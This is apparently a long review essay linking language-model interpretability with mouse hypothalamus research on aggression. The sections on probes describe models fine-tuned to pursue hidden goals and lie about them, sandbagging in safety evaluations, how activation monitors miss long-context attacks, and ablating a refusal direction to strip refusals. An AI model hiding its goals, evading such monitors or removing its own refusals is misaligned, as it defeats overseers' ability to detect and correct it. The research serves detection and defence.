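The probe raises a flag when p exceeds a threshold τ. To set τ, researchers often run the probe on ordinary conversations and pick the value that only 1% of them exceed. That 1% is the false-positive rate, and recall is the share of deceptive replies that the probe flags at that threshold. Many papers instead emphasize the AUROC, the probability that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation). The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use, so it can be high even when the probe misses many deceptive replies at a usable threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for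 falsified claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, yet it caught 56.8% of the positive cases at a 2% false-positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%.

Low false-positive rates matter because deception is presumably rare in ordinary use. If 100 of 100,000 replies are deceptive, a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate correctly flags 95 replies and wrongly flags 999.

### Probes for strategic deception

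In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two simple datasets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained replies to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, such as when the model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms in a safety evaluation. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to a 1% false-positive rate on unrelated chat, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still judged this too weak for a robust defence.

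Later tests support that caution. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. Many of the eight earlier linear probes they tested did badly, especially when the true and false answers both appeared under the same character's instructions, so the instructions no longer showed which answers were lies.

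To find out what the probes were tracking, von Klinski's team built three datasets in which truth conflicts with another property. In one, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that tracks compliance instead of truth will misclassify both answers. The other two datasets set truth against how probable an answer is and whether it matches a character's private belief. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. The orientation decoders may have had a similar problem if they relied on the edges of the stimulus. A classifier that relies on an accidental signal works only while that signal matches the intended one.

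The earlier probes seem to have failed because of their training data, not because access was coarse. Von Klinski's team trained another linear probe on elementary facts, with some answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three tests. The vector already contained a usable direction, but the earlier training data had led the probes to learn something else.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) put most of their effort into the training data. They assembled 163,016 transcripts and labelled each by whether the last reply contains a knowing falsehood, a statement the model believes to be false. In the training transcripts, the falsehood contradicts well-known facts or something earlier in the conversation, so the label doesn't depend on which model wrote the reply.

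In their most interesting test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One version, for example, fabricates citations on AI-safety questions. The same denial can be a lie from one version and true from another, so a reader cannot spot the lies from the text alone. They asked each version about its own goal and about goals it did not have, and checked whether a probe could separate the false denials from the true ones. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. The researchers suspect that this last version does not represent itself as having the goal in that context. The AUROC rose to 0.93 after they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation.

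These detection results are good, but they don't show that detection requires internal access. The team also appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to "No" and "Yes". This simple test had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight versions, against 0.908 for the probe.

One of the eight versions steers users who ask about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. For enterprise users, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. For free users, whom the model doesn't steer, it flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in its free-tier role may not "believe" it has the goal. The probe detects the model's state during one conversation, so an auditor who tested as a free user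 would find almost no sign of the goal.

### Raw activations against learned features

If an SAE splits the residual stream into meaningful concepts, a probe built on a few relevant features should be more reliable than one that can use anything in the vector. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this idea on harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. The test prompts included harmful requests surrounded by unfamiliar jailbreak wording, and harmless requests about harmful-sounding text, such as asking for synonyms of its key words.

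A linear probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC of about 0.999 on new prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data properly. Probes on about 20 features could fit it, but they did distinctly worse than the raw probe on the new prompts, where Smith and colleagues had expected features to help. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

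In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks. They tested whether adding SAE probes helps a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. With plentiful, balanced data, the SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them brought no meaningful average improvement when data was scarce or unbalanced, or when some labels were corrupted.

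In one task, a single feature identified sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French. The feature activates on the English phrase but not the French one, so it represents something narrower than its label.

SAE features occasionally did better. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found one feature that beat the ordinary probe on these apparently mislabelled sentences. An SAE learns its features without labels, which may protect them from some labelling errors.

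### How an SAE can lose the signal

With e for the SAE's reconstruction error, v − v̂, a probe on the raw vector computes

w · v = w · v̂ + w · e

A probe on the reconstruction lacks the last term. Training the SAE makes the error e small overall, but gives no special weight to error along the probe's direction w.

Suppose v contains a concept with strength a along its own direction, at right angles to everything else active, and the SAE has a feature for exactly that direction. Under the loss given earlier, with penalty λ, the best activation f for that feature minimises

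(a − f)² + λf

The minimum is at f = a − λ/2 if a is larger than λ/2, and at f = 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 3 shrinks to 2.5 and a concept of strength 0.4 is set to 0. If the noise along the weaker concept's direction is only about 0.1, a probe on the raw vector can still detect it easily. Dropping it adds just 0.16 to a squared error that may be many times larger, so the reconstruction looks nearly as good. Other SAE designs keep a fixed number of the strongest features, but they can also drop a weak concept when enough stronger ones are present.

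Smith and colleagues measured this kind of loss directly by training linear probes on v̂ instead of v. The AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar data, but on the new prompts it fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the chat-trained one. So the reconstruction lost some of the signal that generalises but kept most of it.

The rest of the gap must come from restricting the probe to a few features. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, as Smith and colleagues point out, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. On synthetic data where the true features are known, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of them, despite explaining about 71% of the variance.

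### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept the negative results but argue that they come from the wrong kind of task. In detection, the concept is an input, because someone has already chosen it (harmful intent, for example) and labelled examples of it. SAEs are more useful, they argue, when the concept is the output, as when a researcher asks what distinguishes headlines that people click on from those they ignore. Researchers can't use a probe for that question until someone proposes an answer to test.

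Early in the harmful-intent project, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They cleaned the data before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score, even though the probe outperformed it.

Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found an SAE punctuation feature that separated human from AI-written text, because the AI samples more often ended in a full stop. But they could reach the same conclusion without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it scored highest. The argument for using SAEs for discovery therefore seems right in principle but less decisive in practice. The SAE's remaining advantage is that it offers many separate candidate features, while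 a probe offers one blended direction that someone must then interpret.

### One strong token among a thousand

So far the unit has been a single vector, but a conversation has one at every token position, and an alarm needs one decision. The two simplest ways to combine the scores s₁, …, sₙ are

mean = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

max = the largest of s₁, …, sₙ

If one token in a 1,000-token text scores 10 and the rest score 0, the mean score is 0.01 and the maximum is 10. In a 10-token text, the same token would give a mean of 1, so a threshold on the mean that works for short texts will miss the long one.

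Real scores are noisy. Suppose each token's score also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of 1,000 scores then varies by about 0.03, which hides a shift of 0.01. The largest of 1,000 noise values is typically about 3.2, so a score near 10 still stands out.

The maximum produces more false alarms on longer texts, because every extra token is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. With a threshold of 4, noise alone causes a false alarm in about 3% of 1,000-token texts and in practically every million-token text. The maximum is also poor at detecting weak, sustained signals. If all 1,000 tokens score 0.2 higher than usual, the mean shifts by more than six times its normal variation, while the maximum rises from about 3.2 to 3.4, well within its usual range.

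Kantamneni and colleagues examined an earlier report that SAE probes beat probes trained on raw activations. When both probes read only the last token, the SAE probe won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation probe could also use all tokens, through learned weights. More than half of the apparent advantage of finer features therefore came from reading more of the text.

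### Misuse probes in deployed models

The same problem was more serious for Google DeepMind's monitoring of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used shorter prompts for training because adding very long ones made it 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on attack requests placed before, after or between whole code repositories. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

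The table gives error rates for four of the probes. The last three pass each activation through a small neural network first, so they are not strictly linear.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Learned weights over the whole text | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
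| Maximum of weighted averages in short windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Maximum for each of 20 learned scores, then summed | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |

The four probes perform similarly on short attacks. The probe that uses the mean misses nearly all long attacks, and using learned weights over the whole text helps little. The version with 20 maxima catches every attack but also flags most of the harmless prompts.

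Kramár and colleagues chose the compromise in the third row, which takes the highest average over any window of 10 tokens. In the noisy example, ten-token averages vary by about 0.3, so the largest of a million is usually around 1.5. A request that scores 10 on six neighbouring tokens produces an average of 6. With equal weights, a single token scoring 10 would produce an average of only 1, so the method assumes that harmful text lasts for several tokens or that the learned weights pick out the important one. The probe had an overall weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the same prompts as text, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The findings informed probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

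Labels also differ in how much of a conversation they cover. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe updates a small memory at each token, so its score depends on the current activation and on what came before. An LLM divided the training conversations into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk separately. With thresholds that flagged at most 5% of benign validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new conversations, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%.

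When Alfano and colleagues trained the same kind of probe with one label per conversation, it was worse at locating the harmful part but better at judging whether a conversation contained any harm. An operator therefore needs the finer labels to stop a reply midway, but may do better with coarse ones when reviewing whole conversations afterwards. The text monitors outperformed the probe on isolated requests when few false alarms were allowed, so the probe's advantage may be specific to the long sessions it was trained on.

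### Averaging on purpose

An SAE normally describes one token at a time. In a long transcript this can produce millions of feature activations, many of which concern punctuation or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged first. They took the mean of the residual stream over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and trained an SAE to rebuild that mean:

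x̄ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

Each token's activation is the mean plus a deviation, xₜ = x̄ + (xₜ − x̄), and the SAE receives only the mean. Der and colleagues compare this to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes in a signal and removes fast ones. Details about individual words mostly cancel, while topic and tone survive the averaging because they persist over many tokens. This is the case of the 1,000 tokens that each score slightly higher, where the mean does better than the maximum.

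In one of their examples, the assistant states that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when it is 88. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's included a feature for incorrect answers to digit-exclusion puzzles. The example is striking but hand-picked, and it doesn't show that the model represented the answer as wrong before giving it, because the average includes tokens from the wrong answer itself.

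The larger evaluations used another language model, Claude, as the judge. Claude picked out a turn from ten candidates, using only descriptions of the active features, 95.0% of the time with ordinary features ranked by peak activation and 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged ones, since rare words help to identify a text. But rare words summarize a text poorly, and Claude preferred the turn-averaged features in 79.7% of direct comparisons when choosing the more complete description of a turn's general characteristics.

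The averaging also limits what the features can explain. When applied to single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE has a larger reconstruction error than if it had returned zero every time. A decision to mislead that spans only a few tokens of a long reply could be lost in x̄, just as a short attack is lost in a mean probe score. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents the method as a way to study transcripts that already show worrying behaviour, which suits it better than flagging that behaviour in the first place.

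### What a probe leaves unknown about deception

If a probe correctly flags a model's denial of its hidden goal, at least two mechanisms could explain the result. The model might retrieve the goal, represent the honest answer, and then suppress it. Or fine-tuning might have taught the model to produce the denial directly, while a separate process registers that the denial conflicts with other information in the model. The probe's score could be the same in both cases, but making the model honest would require different interventions.

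The score also doesn't show which heads or MLP neurons supplied the signal, since the residual stream has already summed their outputs. *AgentDecept* replayed transcripts from Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. Such a probe can find signs of deception in a transcript, but it doesn't read the activations of the model that behaved deceptively.

In the hidden-goal experiments, the model's own "Yes" and "No" probabilities separated true denials from false ones about as well as the probe did, so some information about the falsehood evidently affects the output when the model is asked a follow-up question. It is still unknown whether that information travels along the probe's direction, w. Researchers could test this by ablating the activation along w, and then trace which components write to that direction.

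## Attack and mating neurons in the mouse hypothalamus

Neuroscientists stimulate or silence cells and watch how the animal behaves, much as interpretability researchers ablate a probe's direction. They have studied aggression this way for decades, first with electric current and later with light aimed at chosen types of cell. Their main target is the hypothalamus, a structure deep in the brain that controls hunger, mating, fighting and other innate behaviours.

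Electrically stimulating certain parts of the hypothalamus makes cats and rats attack. In rats, the sites that trigger attack form a diffuse "attack area" that crosses several anatomical borders, so the experiments did not identify which cells were responsible. They also did not establish whether the same cells are involved in mating, which activates many of the same regions.

### Two behaviours in one small region

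Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011) addressed both questions in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*. They focused on the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus (VMHvl), which has about 4,000 neurons according to Neuroscience News' *Male and female mice have different brain cells*.

The first experiment used c-fos, a gene that neurons switch on when they are active. Its RNA appears in a cell's nucleus within five minutes and has moved to the rest of the cell by 35 minutes. One slice of tissue can therefore show which cells were active in each of two episodes half an hour apart. When a male mouse fought twice or mated twice, most cells active in the second episode had also been active in the first. When he did one and then the other, the overlap was only 20 to 30%, slightly more than chance.

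The team then implanted bundles of 16 fine wires in 30 mice. VMHvl is so small and deep that all the wires reached it in only five animals, which yielded 104 well-isolated neurons. Of these, 53 fired more during some part of a social encounter: 18 only with males, 10 only with females and 25 with both. Most of the overlap came early, while the mouse was investigating the newcomer, and it shrank as the encounter moved on to attack or mating. The c-fos method had not shown this separation because it combines several minutes of activity into one reading.

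Fourteen of the 18 male-only neurons fired below their resting rate when the mouse met a female, while only two of the 10 female-only neurons did when it met a male. The average activity of all the recorded cells rose as a fight escalated and fell as mating progressed. Someone who saw only that average would probably conclude that VMHvl is a fighting region that switches off during mating, and would miss the cells that respond only to females.

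### Driving a mixed population

Lin and colleagues tried extensively to evoke attack in mice by passing current through VMHvl and failed every time, but they succeeded with optogenetics, in which a virus gives neurons a light-sensitive channel and light from an implanted optical fibre makes them fire. Male mice rarely attack females or castrated males, but 11 of 16 did so within about five seconds of the light coming on. Six of eight attacked a moving inflated glove. The light had little visible effect when there was nothing in the cage to attack.

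The spread of electric current beyond the target cells is a likelier explanation for its failure than the mixture of attack and mating cells, since light drove the same mixture. *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* points out that current also excites nerve fibres passing through, and that VMHvl has only a quarter of the volume in mice that it has in rats. Spread into neighbouring areas matters because light made the mice freeze or flee when the virus had infected adjacent parts of the ventromedial hypothalamus at least as heavily as VMHvl.

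A mixture can still mislead. Let a be the activity of the attack cells and m the activity of the mating cells, both relative to rest. Suppose that the two groups compete, so that the mouse attacks when a − m exceeds 5 and mounts when m − a exceeds 5. Stimulation of strength u raises a by pu and m by qu, which gives

a − m = (a₀ − m₀) + (p − q)u

where a₀ and m₀ are the levels before stimulation. If both groups start at rest and p equals q, no strength of stimulation produces either behaviour, although each group could produce one alone. If p = 1 and q = 0.5, the mouse attacks once u exceeds 10 and never mounts at any strength. The experimenter has one control, which moves both groups in a fixed proportion. Anyone who changes refusal in a language model by adding a single vector faces the same restriction.

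The numbers are invented, and Lin and colleagues could not tell whether the competition arises within VMHvl or comes from elsewhere. But the equation fits another of their results. If mating lowers a₀ to −10, attack requires u above 30 instead of 10. In the experiment, light that reliably triggered attacks on females before mounting often failed to do so during intercourse, but four times as much light triggered attacks during intercourse in five of seven males.

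Silencing the region seemed to confirm that it was for fighting. Lin and colleagues gave 33 male mice a channel that stops neurons from firing when the animal receives a drug. The drug reduced fighting without changing mounting, and a quarter of the males did not attack at all.

### Narrowing the target to one cell type

In *Sexually dimorphic neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus govern mating in both sexes* (2013), Yang, Chiang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about mating by using a virus to kill only the VMHvl neurons that make the progesterone receptor. These were about 2,000 cells, roughly half of the neurons there. Of 15 treated males whose neighbouring neurons were intact, 20% attacked an intruder, compared with 75% of controls, and 27% mated, compared with 67% of controls. The treated males still sniffed other mice, marked their territory and directed their courtship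 calls mostly at females.

Lin and colleagues suggested that silencing left mating intact because VMHvl is already quiet at that stage. Yang and colleagues suspect that the silencing was incomplete or missed the relevant cells, and their own result supports this. They make a similar argument about older studies in females, where damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus reduced sexual behaviour, increased it or left it unchanged. Those experiments probably affected different mixtures of cells and passing fibres. When Yang's team killed only the progesterone-receptor cells, females spent less than a twentieth as long in the mating posture.

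More than 92% of these cells also make an oestrogen receptor, Esr1. Earlier light stimulation of VMHvl as a whole had produced attack but no mounting. In *Scalable control of mounting and attack by Esr1+ neurons*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2014) stimulated the Esr1 neurons. Under weak light, males closely investigated the other mouse and often went on to mount it, whether it was male or female. Stronger light produced attack.

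The same genetic type could therefore produce different behaviours depending on how strongly the experimenters stimulated it. Brighter light makes cells fire more, but it also reaches cells further from the fibre, so the behaviour might change because one population crosses a threshold or because a second one is recruited. It is also unclear whether the mounting was sexual. Caltech, where the team worked, announced the discovery of "the Seat of Sex and Violence in the Brain", but the same laboratory later treated mounting between males as a mild form of aggression.

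Dividing the cells more finely by gene has settled some of this in females. *Reproductive function and behaviors* describes an experiment that split the Esr1 cells by a second gene, Cckar. Inhibiting the cells with Cckar greatly reduced the mating posture and spared mothers' aggression towards intruders, while inhibiting the cells without it did the reverse. *Neuroendocrine regulation of female aggression* reports that in virgin females of one common strain, stimulating the cells that make both receptors produced only mounting, but stimulating a narrower group marked by the gene Npy2r produced attack. Stimulating the broader group did produce attack in lactating females of the same strain, so the animal's condition matters as well as the cell type.

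### A slow signal across many neurons

Few Esr1 neurons fire during attack and stop when it stops, though one might expect many to do so if these neurons cause attack. Even in Lin's recordings, only five of the 43 neurons that responded to males fired exclusively during attack. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) confirmed the pattern in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, using head-mounted microscopes that track calcium, a marker of firing, in individual cells. Most of the 306 Esr1 neurons they recorded in three mice responded to either males or females, and very few responded to a particular action. Many neurons in the medial preoptic area, a nearby region that promotes mating, did respond to particular actions.

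The scarcity of attack cells left two possibilities. The few attack-specific neurons might do all the work, or the signal might lie in a combination of neurons that look unspecific individually. Nair and colleagues tested the second possibility by fitting a model that compresses the activity of all the recorded neurons into seven or eight numbers, z, and predicts how they change. In simplified form,

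z(t + Δt) = A z(t) + input

The full model switches between three or four versions of the matrix A during an encounter. The researchers gave it no labels for the mouse's behaviour. Each eigenvalue λ of A corresponds to a pattern of activity that fades at its own rate, with a time constant

τ = −Δt / ln |λ|

For example, if the model takes ten steps per second, λ = 0.999 gives a time constant of about 100 seconds and λ = 0.95 gives about 2 seconds. Once input stops, activity along each pattern shrinks as

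zᵢ(t) = zᵢ(0) e^(−t/τᵢ)

After 20 seconds, the slow pattern keeps 82% of its activity and the fast one has essentially none. These dynamics form an approximate line attractor. After any disturbance, the fast patterns die away and the population's activity returns to a line, then moves slowly along it. In a perfect line attractor, the slow time constant is infinite, so activity stays where it lands on the line and its position reflects the sum of past inputs. With a finite time constant, the effect of each input gradually fades.

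Recording one neuron can't reveal this structure. Suppose that neuron 1 fires at z₁ + z₂ and neuron 2 at z₁ − z₂, where z₁ is slow and z₂ is fast. A reading of 5 from neuron 1 could mean a lasting state (z₁ = 5, z₂ = 0) or mostly a passing reaction (z₁ = 1, z₂ = 4). With readings from both neurons, half the sum gives z₁ and half the difference gives z₂. Some real neurons ramp up and stay active, so an electrode might well pick up a trace of the slow signal, but a single ramping cell would not show whether the rest of the population returns to the line after a disturbance.

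In all six mice, Nair and colleagues found one pattern much slower than the others, with an estimated time constant of over 100 seconds. About 20% of the neurons contributed to it. Its value, normalised to each recording, averaged 0.30 while the mice sniffed an intruder, 0.66 while they mounted him and 0.82 while they attacked. It stayed high during the pauses of about five seconds between attacks. Driving the cells harder may move the population further along the line, which would help explain Lee's graded stimulation results.

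A supervised decoder would have been a poor way to find the slow pattern. When the researchers trained one to distinguish attack from sniffing, the direction it used explained only 0.3% of the variance in neural activity, while the slow pattern explained 19.5%.

Nair and colleagues scored each mouse by log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ is the longest time constant and τ₂ is the second longest. They reported that every mouse scored above zero, but this is weaker evidence for the attractor than it sounds, because τ₁ is by definition at least as long as τ₂, so the score can't be negative. The comparison with the preoptic area, which scored close to zero, is more informative.

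A signal that climbs slowly will correlate with any behaviour that escalates slowly. Nair and colleagues tested their decoding thresholds across different mice, which guards against chance drift in one recording but not against a signal that rises with time in every encounter. Their observations with a second intruder are better evidence. When they removed one male and introduced another 30 to 60 seconds later, activity jumped away from the line and then returned to almost the same point on it.

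VMHvl had similar slow patterns during fighting and mating, but the neurons that made up the two patterns overlapped by less than 8%.

### Pushing activity along the line

A fitted model can't show whether VMHvl sustains the slow activity or merely receives it from another region. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair et al., 2024) tested this by stimulating individual neurons chosen for their place in the model. The equipment requires the mouse's head to be fixed, which prevents fighting, so the mice watched another male attack instead. In freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the slow pattern were the same for watching and fighting.

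After removing the other mice, the researchers used light to drive five neurons that contributed strongly to the slow pattern, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. Each pulse moved the population's activity further along the line, and the activity decayed only partly before the next one. The effect levelled off after the third pulse. Driving five neurons from a fast pattern pushed activity off the line, but it soon returned to about where it had been. If the researchers had first moved activity along the line, it returned to the new position, as expected of a line attractor. Driving randomly chosen neurons outside both patterns did not move activity along either pattern.

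Vinograd and colleagues also stimulated single neurons while recording others. Stimulating one slow-pattern neuron raised activity in other slow-pattern neurons, including some more than 50 micrometres away, but had little effect on fast-pattern neurons. The stronger these connections were in a mouse, the more slowly its neural activity had decayed after it watched a fight (r² = 0.87 across eight mice). Connection strength did not predict how quickly activity rose, so the rise may depend on input from outside VMHvl. In simulations with realistic connection densities, signals lasting about 20 seconds could sustain activity for long enough, but ordinary fast transmission between neurons could not.

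Such slow signals might come from neuropeptides, chemical messengers that include oxytocin and vasopressin. *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling* (2024) reports that disrupting the receptors for these two in adult Esr1 neurons eliminated the line attractor and reduced attacks. Total activity fell only slightly, so a recording of the region's summed activity would have shown little change.

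These experiments are good evidence that VMHvl itself helps to sustain the slow activity, but weaker evidence that position on the line determines how aggressive a mouse is. Stimulating the slow-pattern neurons produced no obvious change in the behaviour of the head-fixed mice, and losing the receptors could reduce attacks in some other way. Earlier, Nair and colleagues found that mice with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77 across 14 mice), but that is a correlation. What is still missing is an experiment that moves activity along the line in a mouse that is free to fight, using only the neurons that contribute to the line.

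A 2025 preprint, *A line attractor maintains aggressiveness during feeding in "hangry" mice*, uses hunger as a more natural manipulation. Moderately hungry mice attacked sooner and more often, and their neural activity rose faster along a more stable line attractor. The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states* reports that starvation abolished the attractor and that aggression fell as well. Hunger changes much else in a mouse, so this evidence is again only suggestive. Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025), in *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, propose more generally that approximate line attractors represent the intensity and duration of internal states.

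David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech has produced most of this evidence, from the 2011 stimulation study to the attractor experiments, so replication by other labs would be valuable. Anderson told The Transmitter that other neurons must read the attractor's signal, but that researchers haven't found them yet. Juan Gallego, a neuroscientist outside the group, praised the causal experiments but doubted that similar stimulation would work as easily in the cortex, where single neurons don't map so clearly onto population patterns.

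### Recording cells separately, then combining them

Lin and colleagues needed recordings from single cells to find that fighting and mating activate partly different neurons within VMHvl, and that meeting a female suppresses most of the neurons that respond only to males. Genetic targeting then showed that the region matters for mating as well as fighting. Neither method explained why activity persists between attacks or how it tracks their escalation, because both depend on the way the activity of many neurons changes together.

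But researchers could find that pattern only because they recorded the cells separately. A bulk recording, like an fMRI voxel, would have merged the cells' signals. The causal test needed even finer access, because the slow-pattern and fast-pattern neurons are intermingled and both make Esr1. If the slow-pattern neurons share another genetic marker, researchers could stimulate them as a group in freely moving mice. Otherwise, researchers will have to keep identifying these neurons from recordings, one animal at a time.

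## Refusal in language models, from one direction down to components and features

Lin and colleagues made mice attack by shining light on VMHvl, although the light activated both attack cells and mating cells. A single control can produce a behaviour without revealing which parts normally produce it. The same problem arises in research on refusal in language models. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and in 2024 researchers found one direction in the residual stream that could switch this behaviour on or off. Later studies have analysed refusal by token position, component and learned feature, and several conclude that it involves more than one direction.

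### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream over each set, and took the difference:

r = (1/|H|) Σ x(t) over t in H − (1/|B|) Σ x(t) over t in B

H is the set of harmful instructions, B is the set of harmless ones, and x(t) is the residual stream at one layer and one token position while the model processes instruction t. The team computed this difference at every layer and every token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They kept the candidate direction that best controlled refusal on separate prompts.

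When Arditi and colleagues ablated the chosen direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refused far fewer. When they added the direction while the models read harmless instructions, the models refused those too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. They called the direction "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal. Because they had selected it for its effect on refusal, the tests show that such a direction exists, but not that it is the only one.

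The method also leaves two things open. Like any direction in the residual stream, r does not show which components wrote it. And the two sets of instructions differ in more than one way, since the models refuse nearly all the harmful ones and answer nearly all the harmless ones. Suppose that the stream contains a vector h whenever an instruction is harmful and a vector f whenever the model is about to refuse:

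x = a h + b f + everything else

Here a is 1 for harmful instructions and b is 1 for refusals, and both are 0 otherwise. If a and b always agree, the difference in means is h + f, and more examples of the same kind will never separate h from f. To separate them, researchers need harmful instructions that the model accepts or harmless ones that it refuses.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

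In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template tokens after the instruction. At the end of the instruction, activations clustered by harmfulness, and a harmful instruction that the model went on to accept lay closer to other harmful instructions. At the end of the prompt, activations clustered by whether the model was about to refuse, and the same instruction lay closer to harmless ones that the model accepts. Averaging over the two positions would blend these patterns.

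In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But a low cosine is weak evidence that two directions have different functions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) estimates that in four other models, activations at the token where the model commits to its reply vary along effectively only 8 to 15 dimensions. In one of them, OLMo-3, a cosine must exceed about 0.4 to stand out from chance, so 0.1 is typical of unrelated directions.

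Zhao's team therefore ran a causal test. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed a task in which the two would have different effects. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

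This is good evidence that the directions differ, but it doesn't show that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm intact. When the request was to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The direction may simply favour negative words. In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction may mostly elicit words with a refusing meaning, and that whether models represent declining as a concept is worth investigating.

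### Tracing the direction to attention and MLP blocks

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) asked which components write the refusal direction. They found the direction at one layer in each of four open models and listed everything upstream of it: the initial token embedding and the attention and MLP blocks in every earlier layer. They then ablated the direction in the outputs of chosen blocks, before those outputs were added to the residual stream, and measured how much of the usual effect on refusal remained. This let them test chosen blocks separately, whereas intervening on the stream affects the sum of all the outputs.

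The 39 upstream components have about 550 billion possible subsets, too many for the team to test. They started with the full set and repeatedly dropped the component that mattered least, stopping when any further removal would weaken the effect by more than five percentage points. The last column of the table gives the result of intervening only on the components they had dropped.

| Model | Upstream components | Subset kept (attention + MLP) | Share of full effect | Effect of the dropped components |
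|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27 | 13 (5 + 8) | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39 | 11 (4 + 7) | 90.9% | 34.6% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 29 | 11 (2 + 9) | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 | 10 (2 + 8) | 100.5% | 17.8% |

Between 28 and 48% of the components reproduced 88 to 101% of the effect. The dropped components had almost no effect by themselves in Gemma and Phi, but they had about a third of the full effect in Qwen, which seems to carry the signal more redundantly.

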